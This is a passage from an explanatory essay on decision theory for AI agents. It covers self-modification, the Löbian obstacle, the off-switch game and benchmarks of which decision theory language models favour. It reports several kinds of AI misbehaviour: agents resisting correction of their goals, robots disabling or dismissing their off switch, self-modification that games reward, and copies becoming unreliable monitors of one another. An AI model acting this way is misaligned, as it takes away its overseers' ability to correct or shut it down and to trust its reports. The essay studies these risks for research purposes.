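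In the most informative experiment, agents chose between two arms, one with a 70% chance of giving a reward of 1 and the other with a 30% chance. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm was a trap, because an agent that chose it could also lose 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent considered the worst case. Regret is how far an agent's reward fell short of what the best policy for its world would have achieved.

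| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 99% prior | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 1% prior | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with a 1% prior | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its caution led to about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's regret.

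The comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent because the misinformed Bayesian was almost certain of something false. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of 10. An agent that knew which arm paid more and assigned probability r to risky worlds would value the trapped arm at 0.7 − 10r and the other at 0.3. It would avoid the trapped arm whenever r was above 4%, so a Bayesian that was merely unsure whether its world was risky would also have been cautious.

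Aryal and colleagues' program handles only a finite number of outcomes, a few hypotheses, and decisions that don't affect later situations. They haven't yet extended it to plans with several steps, where keeping the value of ruled-out possibilities should matter most.

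## When should an agent accept changes to itself?

A program with limited computing power can sometimes do better by rewriting itself than by thinking for longer. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own code, and one that can run programs may be able to write a successor. Before accepting such a change, the agent has to predict how the resulting agent would choose and decide whose goals to judge the results by.

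### Would a causal agent rewrite its decision rule?

A CDT agent would bind itself to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast. An agent that can rewrite its own code can do this without outside help. Suppose it learns on Monday that the predictor will scan its code on Tuesday. The code it has on Tuesday will cause the forecast, so under CDT it should rewrite itself as a one-boxer before the scan.

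Now suppose the predictor scanned the agent on Sunday and predicted its choice, taking into account any later rewriting. By Monday the prediction is fixed, so CDT recommends staying a two-boxer.

Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If a developer is about to copy the agent, CDT recommends that it first rewrite itself to cooperate, because its copy will then cooperate too. Once the copy exists, CDT recommends no change, because rewriting one program no longer affects the other.

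A CDT agent that can rewrite itself turns into a different kind of agent, which Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes. In Newcomb's problem, the new agent takes one box if the predictor examined its code, but both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what it would write. Any successors it writes also take one box only if the predictor's examination came after the original rewrite.

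This cut-off leaves the agent vulnerable to anyone who has its old code. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI system. She can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident of being paid. Before she decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it would never pay. She can predict from the original code whether it will do this, and if she predicts that it will, she won't release the virus. But a system that uses CDT treats her prediction as fixed. If it is sure that she will release the virus, it calculates that the rewrite would make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million, so it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

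If the researcher forecasts by running the old code, Cooper and colleagues' argument about simulations in Newcomb's problem applies here too. Suppose the system thinks it is equally likely to be the real one or the simulation, cares about the real one's money, and expects the other not to rewrite itself. Rewriting itself then has a 50% chance of saving $100 million and a 50% chance of costing $50 million, so even CDT recommends it.

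Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, which CDT does not. They report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this and consider the inconsistency over time rational. CDT evaluates acts by their effects, and adopting a decision rule is an act, so CDT can recommend adopting a different rule without contradicting itself. The instability is a more serious problem for developers, because they can't count on a capable system to fully repair a flawed decision theory by itself. A CDT agent would repair it only for predictions and copies made after the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein think EDT has a similar problem.

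### The Löbian obstacle

If an agent could predict everything its successor would do, it would gain little intelligence by building that successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI, an institute that studies the theory of AI alignment, lists as an open problem how an agent can reason reliably about agents smarter than itself.

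The agent needs a general reason to trust its successor. An obvious one is that the successor reasons as the agent does, and the agent's reasoning is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an agent that relies on formal proof can't use this reason:

1. The agent acts only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the act will achieve its goal.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
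3. It can't check the successor's acts one by one, so it tries a general argument. The successor will do b only if it has proved that b achieves the goal. Whatever T proves is true, so b will achieve the goal.
4. For this argument, the agent has to prove from T, for each possible b, that if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves it.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about b only if it can also prove outright that b achieves the goal. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that every act its successor might take is safe.

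An agent can avoid this by using stronger axioms than its successor. If it adds to T the axiom that everything T proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can only trust a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

Some systems allow trust to continue for ever, but they can fail in a different way. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but can do so on any day. Each day it trusts its later self to get the button pressed, so it leaves the job for the next day and never presses the button.

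Other proposals change what the successor may do or how the agent reasons. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a 2013 paper, shows that the problem is much easier if the successor is allowed to think but not act. The agent can then consider each of the successor's conclusions separately, instead of having to trust them all in advance. For a self-modifying program, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

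*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes a logic that doesn't imply Löb's theorem. Deriving the theorem requires, among other things, that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. The logic describes agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs but don't always know whether they know something. The logic may suit agents that learn from experience, but formal proof meets the requirement, since anyone who has a proof can prove that it exists.

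A third option is to rely on arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies estimators that revise their conclusions when given new arguments. If such an estimator trusts itself, it should change its estimate when it learns that a good argument for a claim exists, even before it is given the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out. But probabilities alone may not be enough, since MIRI notes that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

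It is also unclear how much the obstacle matters in practice. Engineers often prove facts about particular programs even though no method works for every program. The builders of self-improving software mostly use tests, which avoid Löb's theorem, but a good test result doesn't establish that a program will produce good successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code and favour the versions with the best scores on programming benchmarks. They found that a version's score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement.

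### Agents that approve of their own design

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, replace proofs with expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance to modify that self, it would not prefer to do so. They prove that updateless agents trust themselves in this sense under certain conditions.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that only the policy's behaviour affects the payoff, so it makes no difference, for example, whether a program is written in Python or C++. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it and is worth the same, so the agent never has anything to gain by rewriting itself.

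But an agent that has already settled all its responses leaves no decisions to its later self. Demski and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about an agent that chooses one response at a time. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will use the same rule. This theorem needs much stronger assumptions. Each modification can change only one response, and the agent must expect its separate choices to fit together. The agent must also value its later choice as highly as if it already knew the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They have not yet extended the theorem to agents with limited computing power, which have the most to gain from a smarter successor.

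### Which goals should an agent judge by?

A change can also affect what an agent wants. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess program that types its moves and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

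Suppose each step counts for 10% less than the one before, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the program leaves its goals alone, it will earn 0.5 per step on average, for a total of 5. If it changes them, it will stop trying to win and earn only 0.1 per step, for a total of 1. Whether it makes the change depends on how its designers told it to evaluate the future:

| Design | How it evaluates the future | Value of no change | Value of the change |
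|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goals, assuming that it will behave as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goals, allowing for how its behaviour will change | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic program makes the change. The ignorant one is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic one refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy for its original goals will change only to policies that serve those goals equally well in the situations it actually meets. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain.

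The theorem assumes that the agent can foresee the effects of each modification. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins. Above all, it guarantees only that changes are harmless by the agent's original goals. If the designers got those goals wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction. It may also stop itself from exploring or learning new values if it expects these to lead to worse results by its present goals.

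### The off-switch game

Developers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems that suggest such an agent is hard to design. Agents that meet some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to influence whether anyone presses the button, even when they must give something up to do so.

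*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a solution in the agent's uncertainty about its goals. A robot wants whatever a certain person wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out an act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let her decide whether to switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the uncertainty by having Nature draw the act's value at random. Only the person knows this value.

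Suppose the robot thinks the act has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −8. Its options are then worth:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best to let her decide, because she will stop the act exactly when it would do harm. The robot has this reason to defer only because her choice depends on the act's value. If lightning disabled the robot 40% of the time, regardless of the act's value, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68.

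Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, letting her decide is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. With U for the act's value to her and E for the expected value, the reason is that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of choosing after learning U, and the right side is the value of choosing without knowing U. The inequality is an instance of a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it well. The robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive or negative, and waiting for that decision does not reduce the robot's payoff.

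### When the robot stops deferring

People make mistakes. Suppose the person judges the act correctly with probability r, whether it is good or bad. Letting her decide is then worth

0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 8 = 9.2r − 3.2

This exceeds the 2.8 from acting at once only if r is above about 65%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the toddler turn it off.

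They also consider a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring improves on its best alternative by

σ² × S − |μ| × P(C)

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the act as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is less certain and when her decision depends more strongly on the act's value.

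For the same reason, a robot that learns more about what people want will have less reason to defer. If it becomes 99% sure that the act is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.82 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.90, so it would defer only to someone who is right more than 99.2% of the time. This is good for the person if the robot's confidence is justified, because her mistakes would do more harm than the robot's. But if the confidence comes from a flaw in how the robot learns, she loses the chance to stop it when she most needs to. A robot with other sources of information might also disable the switch, find out what the act is worth, and then decide.

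Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the person, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI system might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

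The first is a real possibility for some of the decision theories discussed earlier. An agent that follows EDT, for example, refuses a free look into Newcomb's opaque box. The theorem about free information doesn't apply there, because it assumes that looking is not evidence of something bad. A defender of the off-switch game can reply that pressing an ordinary off switch rarely involves such a predictor.

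As for Neth's second reason, a robot doesn't need certainty to defer. In the example above, it only has to think that the person's decision will match her real interests more than 65% of the time. But that estimate comes from the robot's own model of people. If the model is wrong, the robot may dismiss a sound decision to switch it off as a mistake. MIRI adds that an agent built to be uncertain about its values would still have a reason to resist changes to the framework it uses to learn them, even if that framework is what needs correcting.

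## Which decision theory do trained AI systems follow?

The chess program and the off-switch robot choose by rules that someone wrote down, but a language model's way of choosing results from training, in which developers adjust its weights until its outputs score well. The question of which decision theory a model follows can therefore mean which theory it endorses, how well it can work out what each theory recommends, or what it does when points or money depend on its choice. A person can explain CDT perfectly, argue against it and still take both boxes, and a model might do the same.

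### Learning when the world reacts to the policy

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a reward depends only on the situation and the act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the reward also depends on the agent's policy. The paper gives the example of a driverless car that experiments by choosing at random each day whether to drive cautiously or aggressively. Other drivers treat it the same either way, and caution probably works better because it prevents accidents. But once people know that every car of that type is cautious, they may cut in front of these cars more often. Journeys then take longer, and caution improves safety less than the experiment suggested.

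Their model, a Newcomblike decision process, has the same parts as the standard one: states, acts, a discount factor, and rules for the next state and the reward. The difference is that both rules may depend on the policy as well as on the state and the act. Newcomb's problem needs only one state. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p. The transparent box always holds 5. The two acts are then worth:

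- One box: 10p
- Both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole earns p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p on average, which is highest when p is 1.

Bell and colleagues analysed value-based learners, which estimate the value of each act in each state and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. Whatever p is, such a learner finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. It therefore takes both boxes more and more often, and its average reward falls towards 5.

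They proved that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, which here means that every act it prescribes is optimal for an agent with that policy. The estimates become accurate only if the learner keeps trying every act. A learner that stops exploring early can get stuck taking one box because it never learns how much taking both would pay.

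Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Damascus problem with free travel, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. A learner that takes the act with the higher estimated value, apart from rare random exploration, never does this. Learners whose choice probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates often do better. In a variant where surviving is worth 10 and meeting Death in Aleppo is still worth 5, those that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which even these learners drift away from the only ratifiable policy.

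All these learners compare acts while holding the policy fixed, much as CDT holds the forecast fixed. A reward learner can instead assign values to whole policies. It would then discover that taking one box yields more reward, and Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners end up doing what EDT recommends.

### Scores from an overseer

Sometimes the reward comes from an overseer, a person or a model that judges the agent's act. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise an overseer's score. If the score is an expected utility, two decision theories guide the agent, according to the summary in Liu, Hartmann and Price's *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (2021). The agent uses one to choose the act that will score best, and the overseer uses the other to calculate the score.

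An agent's behaviour can reflect either its own decision theory or its overseer's, depending on how the overseer scores it. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who can't see into the opaque box might score each act by its expected payoff. If the overseer follows evidential decision theory (EDT), it gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will then take one box, because doing so causes it to get the higher score. If the overseer instead opens the boxes and scores the agent by the money it got, the agent's own theory determines the choice, and a CDT agent takes both. Developers who use one model to grade another could therefore pass on the grader's decision theory without meaning to.

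### What models endorse and how well they reason

Most of the evidence about language models comes from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. It has 407 capability questions, whose answers two specialists agreed on, and 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether to take one box (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). One capability question, reprinted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, describes someone who could wear a sleep mask before facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The mask could help a follower of EDT, who would take both boxes if she saw the money in them.

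The best models answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. Random guessing would get 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Models that do better on these questions tend to favor EDT on the attitude questions. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this link in 2024. Anthropic found it again when it tested Claude Opus 4.7, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a commentary on those tests, describes a nearly perfect trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a single model, confirms the link for newer models and reports that both scores rise when a model uses more computation to answer.

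The correlation between a model's capability and its rejection of CDT's answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, about 0.55 among OpenAI's, and about 0.8 across all developers. A model's overall capability still helps to predict its attitude to a scenario after controlling for how well it answers the capability questions about that scenario. This suggests that the correlation does not arise only because all models lean towards EDT and the more capable ones work out more reliably what EDT recommends.

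### EDT or FDT?

Models that prefer EDT's answers on DTBench may actually favor FDT, since the two theories almost always agree on these questions. They agree so often partly because the set contains very few cases like the smoking lesion. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 denies that it endorses EDT. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 answers to an open-ended question.

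Anthropic looked for more evidence in Mythos 5's written reasoning. In 102 transcripts, the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times. In one of those cases, a researcher blackmails an AI system that trades shares, demanding $100 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay, although EDT recommends paying.

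This suggests that FDT describes Mythos 5 better than EDT does, but the 12 cases rely on the model's own view of what FDT recommends, since DTBench has no expert answers for FDT. The evidence on Opus 4.7 suggests the opposite. A member of the DTBench team examined the 17 clear attitude questions on which that model didn't fully agree with EDT. In 13 of them, FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so the model was departing from both theories. In one, it chose the equivalent of giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends against that choice, and so does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence.

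Some attitude questions also measure other things. In one, a programmer asks an AI assistant whether her program will behave as she intends, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that follows CDT. The model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no every time, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same.

### Training a model to defect

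Bell and colleagues' theorems cover simple learners that estimate the value of each act. Developers usually train language models differently, by making whole answers more or less likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) reports the effect of one such method on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each of 32 prompts described a single prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model given the same prompt. In one prompt, two stallholders at a fair had to decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. The prompts avoided words such as "cooperate" and "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

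In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to a prompt. The researchers scored each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, subtracted the group's average score, and made the answers with a positive result more likely. Most of the prompts used the payoffs of the earlier twin prisoner's dilemma. If 90% of a large group cooperates, the scores are:

- Cooperate: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
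- Defect: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

The group's average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more likely, and the same happens with any other mixture. The model ends up defecting and earning 0, although it would earn 1 if it always cooperated.

The subtraction mainly reduces noise. Some readers of the study blamed it for the effect, since it gives a group of cooperators the same result as a group of defectors. But defectors outscore cooperators in the same group even without it, because the method compares answers while treating the rest of the group as given. Rewarding each pair with its total score would reverse the effect. Cooperating would then bring a higher reward whatever the other instance did, as it does for twins who value each other's payoff as much as their own.

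After being trained to defect, Kimi also endorsed CDT more often when asked about decision theory. Training converged after 70 steps. In 1,000 answers to an open question about which decision theory is correct, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, and several others concerned groups of agents or abstract questions.

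The change also depended on the wording of the question. In 18 of 20 answers, the trained model called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational, compared with none before training. But when asked whether LessWrong, the forum where many supporters of FDT write, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, the model never answered yes, before or after training. In its written reasoning, it argued for the forum's view that cooperation is rational and then accepted it.

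The study shows that this kind of training can push a model towards CDT, but not that it normally does. The researchers chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on games like these, and that in more general settings with several agents the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker. Further training for the attitudes a developer wants might easily override it. They have no good estimate of the effect's size in ordinary training.

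Defection alone wouldn't show that Kimi had adopted CDT, because EDT sometimes recommends defecting against a copy too. Two instances with the same weights can still make different choices, since their outputs are partly random. A model that knew it cooperated exactly 60% of the time would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice, so under EDT it should defect. Now suppose the model has no idea how often it cooperates, and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Cooperating would raise its estimate of the rate to 2/3, and defecting would lower it to 1/3. The two acts are then worth:

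- Cooperate: 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3
- Defect: 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

EDT recommends cooperating only if the model thinks its cooperation rate is probably close to 0% or 100%. Kimi's new answers about predictors and about the correct theory are therefore better evidence of a move towards CDT than its choices in the training games.

### Are models' choices consistent?

Economists have tested a more basic assumption, that a model's choices fit some utility function. Suppose apples cost $2 and loaves $1 on Monday, and a shopper buys four apples and one loaf for $9. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and four loaves, again for $9. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $6. If she prefers more food to less, no utility function fits both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out this pattern and longer cycles of the same kind. Sydney Afriat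 proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits a utility function of the usual kind if and only if it satisfies GARP.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, food, and sharing with others. They measured consistency with an index that equals 1 if the choices satisfy GARP. Otherwise, the index is lower the more the budgets must shrink to remove the contradictions. The shopper above would score 0.67. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 in every area, higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

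These tests were easy, with two goods and fairly few budgets. Chen and colleagues found that the scores changed with the wording of the choices but barely with the age or sex they assigned to the model. *Revealed Rationality* cites later work in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. In a test by Cooper and colleagues, even the best models of August 2026 fell well short of full consistency. The test checks, for example, whether a model ever assigns a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone.

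High consistency on budgets is also no evidence of which decision theory a model follows. The budget choices involve no predictor or copy, so CDT and EDT recommend the same purchases.

### What models do in games

Games come closer to testing behaviour. In 2026, researchers had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 standard games, making about 827,000 decisions in total. The models behaved similarly in games where players only need to coordinate, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was the best predictor of its cooperation rate, while scores on capability tests didn't predict it. Over four generations of OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

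A model can cooperate for reasons other than following EDT. In a repeated game, even a selfish causal agent may cooperate to avoid retaliation. The newest Google models seem to fit this description, since they cooperated until the other player could no longer punish them and then always defected. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, when retaliation was impossible. They may have treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's, or just given weight to the other player's payoff. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary how similar the players are while keeping the payoffs the same, as the experiments with similarity scores did.

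### Text, reasoning or reward?

Nobody has established why more capable models reject CDT. They may have learned to do so from their training text, because FDT is a niche topic and the people who write about it at length are mostly its supporters. A model may also infer from a question about FDT that the person asking favours it. In the blackmail case, Mythos 5 recognised the problem, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing, and called refusal the expected answer. Prompts can also change the result. In one test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only one after being told to ignore what most philosophers think.

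Another possibility is that better reasoning leads to these answers. The best evidence is Anthropic's finding that agreement with EDT rises when the same model thinks for longer, because extra thinking changes neither the training text nor the weights. The text could still have an influence, though, because a model that thinks for longer has more opportunity to remember what others have written. It also has more opportunity to notice that someone is testing it. Comparisons between models are even harder to interpret. Among Anthropic's flagship models, rejecting CDT is as closely correlated with release date as with capability, so anything else that changed between releases could be responsible.

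Reward can also change a model's views, and it pushed Kimi towards CDT. If developers already did a lot of training in which copies compete for individual rewards, capable models would probably favour CDT, or at least act on it. One of DTBench's developers takes the opposite trend as a sign that AI companies aren't yet doing much of this training. Training in which a team of agents shares one reward would instead push models towards cooperation, and perhaps towards the theories that recommend it. That could help when copies work on a task together, but Anthropic warns that it might make the models less reliable as monitors of one another.

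## How do philosophy, computer science and economics differ on these questions?

Developers face the practical question of whether copies of a model should cooperate. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists tend to answer it differently, partly because they judge different things by different standards.

| | Philosophy | Computer science | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they judge | An act | A program or policy | An equilibrium among several players |
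| Standard of success | The act is rational given the agent's beliefs and desires | The program does well across a range of environments | No player gains by changing strategy alone |
| Evidence | Verdicts on particular cases | Theorems and benchmarks | Axioms and observed choices |
| Limits on computation | Usually set aside | Often part of the problem | Usually set aside, sometimes treated as a cost |

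A philosopher discussing Newcomb's problem typically asks whether taking both boxes is rational for someone who is already in the room. A computer scientist is more likely to ask which program would earn the most against the predictor. An economist also asks what the predictor gains from being right, because an equilibrium depends on every player's payoffs. In *Game Theory* (2007), the economist Ken Binmore gives the predictor a motive, which is to catch the chooser out.

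Every field has exceptions. The philosopher David Gauthier held in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if no other disposition would yield more utility. Meacham's theory of commitment has a similar aim, and some philosophers now call this approach "success-first" decision theory. The philosophy textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* denies that games need a separate decision theory, since a player can maximise expected utility in a game as in any other situation. In economics, Strotz studied a single planner, so his work involves no equilibrium between different people. Some computer scientists judge acts, as Soares and Fallenstein do in their search for an ideal decision procedure.

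The fields also differ in what they count as evidence. A philosopher may reject a theory because it implies that someone should take a box with a bomb in it. An economist is more likely to ask what people do after some practice. Binmore (2006) reports in *Why do people cooperate?* that Nash equilibrium predicts behaviour fairly well if the game is simple, the players have enough at stake and they have time to learn. Slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. But in similar experiments, where a group pays for something that benefits everyone, 90% end up contributing nothing. Binmore thinks newcomers are following habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again. Behavioural economists such as Ernst Fehr disagree, and attribute much of the cooperation to people's concern for one another's payoffs.

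The fields also disagree about benchmarks. Tit for tat won a tournament of 63 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, held by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Binmore, reviewing Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, complains that social scientists run simulations to find equilibria that they could often calculate directly. When another researcher repeated Axelrod's simulation of evolution among the 63 programs, tit for tat ended up with only about a sixth of the population. When that researcher started instead from the 26 simplest possible programs, a strategy that never forgives a defection usually made up more than half of the final mixture. A program's success in a tournament therefore depends heavily on which other programs enter.

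Economists who allow for limited computation, such as Simon, Lipman and Rubinstein, disagree about how to model it. Binmore argues that people reach an equilibrium by trial and error, without calculating it, but trial and error doesn't help an agent that faces a new problem only once. Computer scientists also sometimes ignore limits on computation, most clearly in AIXI, which nobody could run.

Computer scientists have also borrowed from economics. Programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour often assume that people choose option c with a probability proportional to

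exp(β × EU(c))

where β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, a person picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 5. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people's mistakes are often systematic, whereas this formula treats them as noise.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma in three fields

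In 1979, David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In his version, each of two prisoners may take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000 alone. These payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem. Lewis thought a rational prisoner takes the $1,000. His comparison also made Newcomb's problem less far-fetched, because anyone who resembles the chooser closely enough can replace the predictor.

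The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the opposite conclusion. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he describes a one-off game he ran with 20 friends, in which each person made a single choice that applied to their pairings with all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If everyone had cooperated, each would have received 19 × $3 = $57. Instead, 14 people defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each.

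Hofstadter thought that fully rational players who know that the others are rational too will reason alike, so each should choose the option that is best if everyone chooses it. Demski explains that Hofstadter called such players "superrational" to avoid arguing over the word "rational", and that he never published a full theory. His idea later helped inspire updateless decision theory.

Binmore calls this reasoning the "fallacy of the twins". He agrees that two rational players with the same problem will make the same choice, but he thinks this is because one choice is irrational and both players avoid it. Neither can therefore assume that the other would follow if he chose differently. If the players' choices are correlated, Binmore adds, they aren't choosing independently, and the game is no longer the prisoner's dilemma. For identical twins whose genes determine what they do, the correct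 model is a game with only one player.

He finds the same mistake in the claim that voters should count the votes of like-minded people as their own. A woman who shares her views with 10,000 fellow citizens might feel she is deciding 10,000 votes, but the others will still vote if she stays at home. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma trivial and wonders why some scholars feel such a need to deny it.

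Computer scientists can reply that for programs, the correlation is a fact of design. If a developer runs a deterministic program twice on the same input, one copy can't cooperate while the other defects. Soares and Fallenstein think CDT goes wrong by ignoring this constraint. They would also cooperate with an opponent that was certain to match them only 90% of the time. With the payoffs from the earlier discussion of program equilibrium, EDT values the options at:

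- Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- Defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

Binmore thinks Newcomb's problem contradicts itself because it requires that the chooser moves after the predictor, that the predictor knows her choice, and that she has more than one choice. If the chooser is a deterministic program and a developer ran a copy of it yesterday, the program moves after the developer, and the developer knows what it will choose. The remaining disagreement is about whether the program has more than one choice. Answering this requires knowing what would follow from an output that the program doesn't give, and there is no accepted theory of that.

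### Which disagreements are real?

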